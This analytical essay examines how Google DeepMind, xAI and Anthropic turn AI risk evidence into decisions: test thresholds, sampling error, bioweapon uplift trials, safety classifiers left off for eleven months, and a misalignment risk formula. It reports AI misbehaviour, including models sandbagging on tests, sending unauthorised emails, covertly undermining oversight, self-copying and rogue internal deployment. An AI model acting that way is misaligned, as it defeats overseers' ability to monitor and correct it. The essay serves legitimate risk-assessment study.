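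The 80% figure in the example poses a more basic difficulty. The margin is calculated entirely in test scores, so somebody still has to decide which score corresponds to severe harm. If the correct figure were 50%, an alert at 55% would come after the danger point, however carefully staff had measured the rate of progress.

### After an alert

The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, in ConductAtlas' copy, reports that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro. Like Gemini 3 Pro, it reached the alert threshold, but Google judged that it did not provide the uplift required for the critical level. Google said it was continuing to deploy mitigations.

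The alert had some effect, because Google DeepMind's procedure requires a closer analysis and a response plan, and most such plans include safeguards. But the cut-off provides very little information about a model that has passed it. On the invented scale, models at 56% and 79% would both have reached the alert but not the critical level. From the card's verbal estimate at the inference layer, a reader learns that the second Gemini model was closer to the critical level than the first, but not how much of the margin remained.

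*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta et al., 2026) calls for carefully distinguishing preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings of risk. An alert is a screening signal. It is designed to go off early, so some alerts will concern models that pose little danger, and confirming a risk requires other evidence.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a wider scope. For weapons of mass destruction, it assesses the model against the critical and tracked levels separately, and considers whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. It also covers outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks, and the key assumptions behind an overall assessment of loss of control. Those assumptions would be a natural starting point for a sensitivity analysis.

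For a model that reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind requires a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and whether comparable models with weaker safeguards are already public. It can release the model if safeguards have brought the added likelihood of harm down to "an acceptable level". A probability estimate would draw on the same factors, and the company expects experts to estimate some of them, but it does not define the acceptable level numerically.

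### xAI's two numerical limits

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, did have numbers. To release a model, xAI required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" on an internal test of biology and chemistry questions. xAI had developed the test with SecureBio, and it included benign questions as well. The other limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI kept both limits in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, and said in both documents that it planned to add more.

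xAI's numerical limits covered only some of the risks. It set none for cyberattacks and relied on its models' basic refusals, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it concluded that its models "generally pose an acceptable risk".

The restricted-query limit tests safeguards rather than ability, so a model that knows a great deal about pathogens can pass if it usually declines to share that knowledge. Refusals therefore mattered for Grok 4, which xAI considered strong in biology and chemistry, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The critique adds that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. A 4% answer rate under skilled attack would indicate much stronger safeguards than a 4% rate on plain questions.

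### Sampling error near a cut-off

xAI stated the 1-in-20 limit without a number of queries or a level of confidence. Suppose the test has 100 restricted queries and a model answers 4 of them. It passes, because 4% is below 5%. But those 100 queries are a sample of the many that users could ask, and another 100 would probably give a somewhat different result. The Wilson method gives a range of true answer rates that are reasonably consistent with the observed one. With p the observed rate, n the number of queries and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

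interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.0592 ± 0.0429) / 1.0384

≈ 1.6% to 9.8%

The simpler formula in introductory textbooks gives 0.2% to 7.8%, but it is unreliable when failures are this rare. Based on the Wilson interval, a model that passes a 5% limit could have a true answer rate of almost 10%. The table shows how often models with different true rates would pass by answering at most 4 of 100 independent queries.

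| True answer rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95% |
| 4% | 63% |
| 6% | 28% |
| 8% | 9% |
| 10% | 2% |

The test reliably fails a model with a true compliance rate of 10% and usually passes one with a rate of 2%, but it is unreliable for rates close to 5%. More than a third of models with a true rate of 4% would fail. Retesting also raises the chance that a model above the threshold passes. If a developer tried five versions of a model, each with a true rate of 8% and each tested on 100 new queries, the chance that at least one would pass is 38%.

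The developer could add a useful margin by requiring the upper end of the interval, rather than the observed rate, to be below 5%. With 100 queries, only a model that answered none of them would pass, since one answer puts the upper end at about 5.4%. A model with an observed rate of 4% would need about 1,825 queries to pass. Many of those would have to be distinct questions, because rewordings of one question provide much less information.

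The MASK limit is so loose that sampling error hardly matters for most models, but it is hard to decide what a pass means. For example, a model that lied in 400 of 1,000 cases would be well below the limit.

### Why a limit on a test is not a limit on harm

A much larger test would fix the answer rate precisely and still leave the harm uncertain. In simplified form:

expected harm = harmful requests × share answered × chance that an answer leads to a successful attack × harm per attack

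xAI's limit restricts only the second factor, and only for questions like those on its test. If a new model is ten times as useful to attackers as the old one and both answer 4% of restricted queries, the new one does ten times the expected harm and gets the same score. The number of harmful requests could also rise tenfold without affecting the result. Google DeepMind's early warning tests bear mainly on the third factor, so they have the opposite gap. They can show that a model has become more useful to an attacker, but not how often its safeguards will fail.

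An average over queries also doesn't show which ones the model answered. xAI's safeguards concentrate on a few critical steps towards a weapon, including planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials and laboratory methods. If 4 of the 100 queries concerned one of these steps and the model answered only those four, it would still pass even though the safeguards had blocked nothing at that step.

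Between August and December 2025, xAI changed its definition of the harm it was guarding against but kept its limit at 1 in 20. In August it focused on events that would kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted the definition in California's new AI law, which covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. If xAI had derived the limit from an amount of harm it was willing to tolerate, it would normally have recalculated the limit when the definition changed.

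MASK is an even less direct measure of the harm. xAI uses it to measure loss-of-control risk, on the grounds that a tendency to deceive makes loss of control more likely. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the limit should be 50%. xAI describes the exact loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

Still, a fixed limit helps outsiders hold a company to its commitments. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, it wrote that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. AI Lab Watch objected that the limit had no exception for a model's intended use, an objection that would have been harder to make so directly if xAI had promised only "acceptable" honesty.

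### From fixed limits to overall judgement

Neither limit appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30. xAI may still use them internally, but the framework no longer commits it to doing so. The new framework calls for a "margin of security" and "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size, and bases the final decision on a judgement of all the evidence. xAI also changed its view of cyber risk, and now writes that frontier models working as agents can already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance and developing exploits.

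| Layer | Google DeepMind | xAI, 2025 | xAI, since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Results compared with an alert threshold | A single rate compared with a limit | Tests described, without limits |
| Inference | Level 2 in intent up to the alert; a verbal estimate after it | Verbal estimates, such as "below" a human professional | Verbal estimates, such as "meaningful uplift" |
| Risk | "Acceptable", in words | "Acceptable", in words | A commitment to estimate probability and severity |
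| Decision | Acceptable below every level; otherwise safeguards and judgement | Rates must be under both limits | Overall judgement with a margin of unstated size |

Google DeepMind's buffer counts as level 2 because it allows for a model being more dangerous than its score suggests. Without data on the buffer's size, nobody can tell how pessimistic it is, which is the usual weakness of a plausible upper bound. xAI's observed rate was a point estimate, although the 1-in-20 limit made it look more rigorous than Google DeepMind's verbal description.

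As described, xAI's 2026 procedure goes furthest at the risk layer. The company says it models each major risk and estimates the probability and severity of harm with "state-of-the-art" methods. Depending on the method, the result could be at level 3 or higher. The framework contains no such estimate, however, and xAI also says there that the probability of particular loss-of-control scenarios is difficult to predict.

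## Anthropic on biological and chemical weapons: uplift trials and thresholds that cannot be ruled out

Google DeepMind and xAI judged their models by comparing test scores with cut-offs. For biological weapons, Anthropic has also run trials with people to measure how much better they plan with a model's help than without it. These trials are closer to real misuse than exam questions are, and Anthropic published the results with error margins. But it has mostly described the resulting risk in words, and in August 2026 it revised one of those words after discovering that some of its safeguards had not been running.

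### The decision to protect Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not used before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these protections make models harder to steal or misuse for catastrophic harm. Earlier models had ASL-2 protections, which were mainly defences against opportunistic theft and training to refuse dangerous requests. The main addition for users is a set of classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of information about weapons.

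When Anthropic announced the change, it said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections. Its policy required them if a model had reached the capability threshold or if Anthropic had not established that the model was far enough below it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. The classification was therefore a plausible upper bound at the inference layer, like OpenAI's precautionary "High" classification two months later.

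Much of the doubt came from one experiment, in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The average score was 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4, and 42% ± 11% for the group with Sonnet 4, a less capable model. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

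Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. This trial could not have shown an uplift of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would be an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, the trial could not have met it either, because the difference could be at most 0.75.

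### Carrying the errors through to the ratio

The reported 2.53 has no error margin of its own, although both of the scores behind it do. A 95% range for the true ratio R comes from solving

(T − R × C)² = 1.96² × (s_T² + R² × s_C²)

where T and C are the average scores with and without the model, and s_T and s_C are their standard errors, the likely sampling errors in those averages. In its account of the trial, Anthropic doesn't say what "±" means. If it is the standard deviation among participants, and each group had nine people, the standard error is 13/√9, or about 4.3 points. If it is a 95% margin of error, the standard error is about 6.6 points. It could also be the standard error itself.

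| | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uplift | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Range if ± is a standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Range if ± is a 95% margin of error | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| Range if ± is a standard error | 1.05 or more, with no upper limit | 0.6 or more, with no upper limit |

On every reading, the range for Opus 4 includes 2.8. If all ratios were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.8 would be roughly 29% on the first reading and 36% on the second. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. It wrote that the result was close enough to the cut-off that it could not rule out ASL-3. In effect, it applied a safety margin without stating its size. Opus 4 would have passed under a rule like xAI's, which only compared the observed figure with the cut-off.

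Sonnet 4 is the harder case because Anthropic concluded that it did not meet the ASL-3 threshold and released it with ASL-2 protections. The trial supports that conclusion on the first reading but not on the second. Anthropic had other evidence, including a finding by biodefence experts, who played the attacker, that Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, and an error margin on the scores would not account for that difference.

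Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group. An error of 13 points is about half of the control group's score but only a fifth of the Opus 4 group's, so on the first reading the control group accounts for about 86% of the variance in the ratio. With the same averages and spread, a larger trial of about 120 people in each group would have been enough to put the top of Opus 4's range below 2.8.

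A larger trial would still have measured only written plans. Every participant made critical failures, so the ratio compares rubric scores and is little guide to how many plans would have worked. Anthropic called such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations. It also wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It did not publish the model's output alongside the trial.

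### From written plans to a laboratory

The main doubt about written plans is that they may not supply tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing. If lacking it is a serious barrier, a novice with an excellent plan will still fail in the lab. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security.

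Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone through five tasks representing the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers registered the design in advance. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

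The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, which means only that chance could easily explain it. The interval runs from a three-quarters reduction in success to more than a doubling. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.4.

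The trial was also much less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had planned. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. This probability distribution for uplift represents uncertainty at the inference layer more fully than Anthropic's single ratio does. The upper end of the range is not comparable with Anthropic's slightly higher cut-off of 2.8, because Anthropic's figure is based on scores for a plan rather than success in the laboratory.

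The evidence on tacit knowledge was mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some of these skills better by watching. Yet 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. The researchers caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

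Small differences in success rates can greatly change an estimate of harm. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI study that Anthropic has cited, considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The laboratory trial's data are compatible with a rise of about 7 points. If the GovAI estimate scales linearly, that rise would take the probability to about 0.75%. The tasks and the setting differ, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a finding of "no significant difference" can still be compatible with a large increase in risk.

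### The February 2026 ratings

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, where it was considering individuals or small groups, "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, which could be worse than anything seen so far, it considered better-funded teams with expert members, and the rating was "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

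The rating for known weapons depended heavily on safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the danger posed by Opus 4 and later models, because it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and its tests only approximated the real tasks. It reused the novice trial result from Opus 4 instead of repeating the trial with its newest model, Opus 4.6. The "very low" rating does not reflect this uncertainty, because Anthropic expected the classifiers to contain whatever the model could do.

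Anthropic quantified one part of that argument. It had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known methods of getting past the classifiers would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it knew of none in the previous six months or more. The predicted rate is a plausible upper bound for one way the safeguards could fail. Anthropic described other ways in words. For example, it called the theft of an exempted customer's access "unlikely, though not implausible". It did not estimate how many people would attempt misuse. Anthropic (2026) later listed biological misuse among the activities it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but disrupted cases set only a lower bound on attempts.

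For novel weapons, Anthropic had not extended the classifiers to every relevant use, partly because doing so could obstruct valuable research. The rating therefore depended on the limits of the model's capabilities, and the evidence about those limits was mixed.

| Evidence on Opus 4.6 | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | PhD-level score of 0.14 | 0.603 |
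| Six computational biology tasks | A lower and an upper cut-off for each | Above the lower on all six, above the upper on three |
| Experts' written virology protocols | At least 1.8 critical failures on average to rule out the threshold | 5.6 |
| Experts' reports on novel methods | Reviewers' concern | None worried every reviewer, some worried a few |

Nine months earlier, models had scored clearly below the lower cut-off on four of the six computational tasks. Anthropic gave more weight to the trials with experts, where the model still made serious errors. It said it had not yet worked out in detail what kinds of help would matter most.

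"Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" could mean that the risk is low on average across everything Anthropic considers possible, in which case "low" already accounts for the uncertainty. It could also mean that the central estimate is low but the truth may be far from it, in which case the average risk is higher than "low" suggests. Suppose the central estimate is 1 in 10,000 per year and the uncertainty is lognormal. If the 90% range extends a factor of 3 either way, the average is about 1 in 8,000. If it extends a factor of 30, the average is about 1 in 1,200. Both would fit the phrase, but the expected harm differs nearly sevenfold.

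### Ranges for novel weapons in August

Anthropic tested later models against the same kind of threshold. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. In one trial, no participant produced a plan that expert graders judged both highly dependent on the model's help and credibly executable. This result is more reassuring if the trial was large. With ten participants, for example, zero such plans would be consistent with a true rate as high as 26%.

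In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated both risks "low", raising its rating for known weapons and leaving the one for novel weapons unchanged. It again stressed substantial uncertainty about novel weapons but also gave numerical estimates, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It put the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. The totals range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

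For a single group, the three upper figures multiply to 1 in 500 and the three lower ones to 1 in 200,000. The totals, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000, are ten times as large, which would fit ten such groups. Assuming ten groups, 90% ranges, and independent lognormal quantities, the median is 1 in 1,000 per decade and the 90% range is roughly 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 170. The chance that the true figure is above 1 in 50 would then be only about 1 in 370. But the three quantities probably aren't independent, since easier access to expertise could make both attempts and successes more common. If they are perfectly correlated, the 90% range is the full 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50.

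These ranges put the "substantial uncertainty" at a factor of 400 from bottom to top. They also show that a risk described as "low" can have a large expected cost. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and in August it considered damage at least ten times that of COVID-19 possible. At the top of the range, 1 in 50 per decade or 0.2% a year, a loss of $160 trillion has an expected cost of $320 billion a year. This figure describes the threat as a whole, not what Anthropic's models add to it.

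Mowshowitz finds the ranges too low, especially for attempts by large states, and points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. This disagreement is useful because a critic can replace 10% with 30% and recalculate. Mowshowitz worries little about the laboratory trial's average uplift of 1.42, more about a speed-up of ten times or more, and most about models that let people do what they previously couldn't do at all.

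Anthropic has tightened its biological safeguards. It defended the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 by arguing that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so the company has to be cautious even when a user's intent is unclear.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic considered what would happen if its classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions. It said this would be somewhat worse than a period when a general method of evading the classifiers was available, and that it expected such events to be rare. By then, the classifiers had been off for one large group of users for about nine months.

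The group consisted of contractors who talk to Claude and rate its answers so that Anthropic can improve it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports from the August document that the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody monitoring the logs could have noticed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for people seeking known weapons.

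In February, Anthropic had described its exemptions from the classifiers as a controlled risk. After manual vetting, it had exempted up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company and a few hundred others, not counting government users with security clearances. The contractors outnumbered these non-government users by almost five to one.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent through these platforms in the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a news report carried by Webull, but worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

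Mowshowitz and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, both note that Anthropic then retroactively raised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". The models' abilities in February had not changed, and as far as anyone knows no harm had occurred. In the first rating, Anthropic had assumed that it was right about where the classifiers were running.

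A simple calculation shows how much that assumption can matter. Suppose the classifiers stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse when they are on. If they are certainly on, 1% of attempts get through. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker's route to the model has no classifier at all:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

The expected share that gets through is eleven times as large, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the safeguard is missing. Making the classifiers ten times as reliable would reduce the total only to about 10.1%. Even a 1% chance of a missing classifier would double the original figure. An assessor who studies only how well the classifiers resist attack, as Anthropic did through bug bounties and outside testing, is therefore improving the estimate of the smaller part of the total.

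This uncertainty is epistemic, so checking can reduce it. In February, Anthropic described regular tests that sent identical prompts through Amazon's and Google's clouds and its own platform to confirm that each blocked the same content. Extending these tests to every route people use to access a model would show how often safeguards are missing. An assessor could then use that frequency instead of assuming that safeguards are always in place.

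## Anthropic on misalignment: a risk formula filled in with words

In August 2026 Anthropic gave numerical ranges for the risk from novel weapons, but in the same document it filled in its formula for misalignment risk with words such as "low" and "unlikely". Roughly, a misaligned model is one that reasons or acts in ways that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable, or that conflict with the principles Anthropic has written for it. Because Anthropic published the formula, outsiders can check whether the words support the conclusion.

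### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic assesses an indirect danger. A model with wide access to the systems of an AI company or government could tamper with safety research, plant weaknesses in software or copy itself to outside computers. Each of these actions could make a later catastrophe more likely, though none would be a catastrophe in itself.

Anthropic first assessed this risk as practice for future obligations. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called it "very low, but not fully negligible". In the full document, Anthropic (2025) said it gave no number because it did not think it understood the routes to harm well enough "to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". That is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but a weaker reason not to publish a range, which can be imprecise and can include differing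 individual estimates.

The rating has since changed twice, though only once in its main word.

| Published | Models at the centre of the assessment | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which only Anthropic uses | Low |

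In April Anthropic said the risk had risen but not by how much. "Very low, but higher than for previous models" could describe a 10% rise or a tenfold one. The ratings also differ slightly in scope. Anthropic's description of the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations in February but left out honest mistakes in August. The rating rose even though the scope, at least on paper, had narrowed.

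Anthropic summed up its February assessment in one phrase, but the analysis behind it was more detailed. Anthropic listed eight routes to harm and rated the factors protecting against each as strong, moderate or weak. The least protected route was "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which copies of a model keep running inside the company without authorisation. Anthropic rated the model's apparent lack of motive as a moderate protection against this route and monitoring as a weak one, and listed no other moderate or strong protections. However, this route would require the model to carry out very complex actions. Anthropic gave no rule for combining the ratings, so they show that this route has fewer protections than the others but not how much more dangerous it is.

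Anthropic also gave something like a sensitivity analysis in words. It said that its prior expectations, alignment tests and safeguards, and the limits of the model's abilities, were all "load-bearing" for most routes. It added that a substantial change in any one of them could raise the risk substantially, but did not say by how much.

One figure in the February document resembles a risk estimate, but it describes the size of the harm, not its probability. Anthropic was most concerned about events that would greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by a relative 50% or more, which would raise a 10% likelihood to at least 15%.

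### The August formula

By August, Anthropic had replaced the list of ratings with an equation. It defines risk as expected catastrophic harm after safeguards have done their work, and divides the part it analyses in detail, "covered risk", into three terms:

covered risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

each term = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

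Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if it has reason to think the misalignment probably exists. Opus 4.6, for instance, occasionally sent unauthorised emails to finish a task. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For the two unknown kinds, Anthropic considers only "severe" cases, meaning those that could contribute to one of its eight routes to harm.

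| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely to mitigate the harm |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No word | Somewhat likely to mitigate the harm |
| Unknown, context-dependent | "Low" for probability and harm together | As at left | Likely to mitigate the harm |

None of the eight main claims behind these entries contains a number. Mowshowitz adds that there seems to be no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", so he finds the conclusion partly a matter of feel. The empty cell is the harm from an undetected model with bad aims in every setting, which is the case where harm could be greatest. Without a value for that harm, "very unlikely" is not enough to determine how large the term is.

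Mowshowitz calls the equation an accounting identity, true by definition but not obviously useful. However, it is true by definition only if the last factor is the share of harm that safeguards miss, and most evidence about safeguards concerns the share of incidents they miss. Suppose 100 incidents are equally likely, and safeguards stop the 90 that would each do 1 unit of harm but miss the 10 that would each do 100. Multiplying the average harm without safeguards, 10.9 units, by the 10% of incidents missed gives 1.09 units. The actual average with safeguards is 10 units, because the missed incidents account for 92% of the potential harm. This pattern is plausible for misalignment, since the abilities that let a model do great damage may also make it harder to stop.

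Two further terms fall outside covered risk. The first is harm through routes that Anthropic has not listed. The second is harm from misalignment that a person or another model has deliberately engineered, for instance by corrupting training data. Anthropic argues that both are low. Mowshowitz disputes the argument about unlisted routes, because the eight listed routes are a fair sample of unexpected ones only if Anthropic had not prepared for those eight in particular. If Anthropic listed its main worries and then addressed them, its results on those eight are weak evidence about the routes it did not list.

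### From "unlikely" to "very unlikely"

Anthropic's strongest rating is for unknown pervasive misalignment, which it considers "very unlikely". It supports this with four sub-claims, each with a weaker word:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experiments in deliberately training misaligned models suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
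- The tests of the models' alignment suggest that it is unlikely.

Weak reasons can add up to a strong one. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where a probability of 25% is 1 to 3. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that reflects its strength. Suppose an assessor starts undecided, at 1 to 1. Suppose also that evidence for "unlikely" would on its own bring the assessor to 25%, and evidence for "somewhat unlikely" to 40%, or 2 to 3. These figures are invented, since Anthropic gives none. Together, the four pieces of evidence give

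odds = 1 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/81

which is a probability of 4.7%. On these assumptions Anthropic is entitled to its "very unlikely".

The four are not independent, though, because they share a premise. Claim 1 in the August assessment is that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. If that is false, a good record and clean test results are much less reassuring, because a badly misaligned model might also have produced them. Anthropic lists stronger covert abilities among the limitations of its analysis and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

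Let c be the chance that Claim 1 is false, and suppose that in that case the evidence cannot distinguish a misaligned model from an aligned one. The combined factor is then

(1 − c) × 4/81 + c × 1

so it can never be lower than c, however many similar pieces of evidence Anthropic collects. But the sub-claims probably don't all depend on Claim 1 to the same degree. Those about earlier models and about testing rest directly on what Anthropic has been able to observe. The two about training rest partly on how hard it is to produce such a model at all. In one earlier experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and needed intensive extra training to stop it from readily confessing. The last column of the table assumes that these two keep their full force even if Claim 1 is false.

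| Chance that Claim 1 is false | Probability of misalignment if all four sub-claims depend on it | If only two do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 8.2% |
| 25% | 22.3% | 12.9% |

With "unlikely" at 25%, as in the rest of the example, the conclusion should be weaker than "very unlikely" in both columns. Anthropic's wording about concealment seems to have become less confident. In February it called Opus 4.6 "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from its tests, and in August it called the newer models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. These claims are not identical, but the second is weaker, and the conclusion it supports still includes the word "very."

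Anthropic could reply that nobody should start at even odds. If the assessor starts at 10%, with the same evidence and a 25% chance that Claim 1 is false, the result is about 3% when all four sub-claims depend on Claim 1. Most people would call that "very unlikely", but it is almost six times the 0.5% that independent evidence would give. Most of the reassurance would then come from the starting figure, which would need its own defence. Anthropic would presumably defend it by citing its experience with earlier models and its knowledge of how it trained these ones, but it has already used both as evidence in the sub-claims.

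The evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests in which models did poorly at concealing their reasoning or disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Other evidence, including studies of what happens inside the models, can reduce this problem, but outsiders cannot easily judge by how much.

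### Replacing the words with numbers

Other fields have faced the same difficulty with words and have published scales for them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tells its authors what probability range each term stands for, and the US intelligence agencies have their own standard.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence standard |
|---|---|---|
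| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |

The two scales can assign different words to the same probability. An intelligence analyst would call 15% "very unlikely" and 40% "unlikely", while a climate scientist would call them "unlikely" and "about as likely as not". Neither scale includes "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely", both of which Anthropic uses.

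For unknown pervasive misalignment, the formula multiplies a "very unlikely" event by the harm that remains after safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work. If "somewhat likely" is read generously as "likely", the product of the first and last factors is between 0 and 3.4% on the IPCC's scale and between 1% and 9% on the intelligence scale. Calculating a risk also requires a value for the harm. If the harm is the increase of one half that Anthropic mentioned in February, and the likelihood of a global catastrophe would otherwise be 10% (an invented figure), that likelihood rises by between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 220 on the intelligence scale. On the IPCC's scale, it rises by at most about 1 in 590, with no lower limit. "Very low" could describe any of these results, but a regulator might well treat 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 220 differently.

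Probabilities expressed in words cause more trouble when an argument has several steps. Anthropic argues that safeguards will probably contain most of the harm from models used inside the company. Its argument is roughly that a model that did harmful things would probably have to try many times, that many of those attempts would probably occur where Anthropic is monitoring, that Anthropic would probably detect at least one of them, and that it could then probably prevent the catastrophe. Each step assumes the one before, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of the four steps' probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

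If each of the four steps is 66% likely, the lowest value that the IPCC calls "likely", the chain has a probability of 19%. For the conclusion to be "likely", the steps would have to average about 90%. On the intelligence scale, where "likely" ends at 80%, the chain comes to between 9% and 41%, so four "likely" steps cannot produce a "likely" conclusion. Anthropic may believe that each step is 95% certain, which would give the chain a probability of 81%, but a reader who sees only the words cannot tell whether the conclusion follows.

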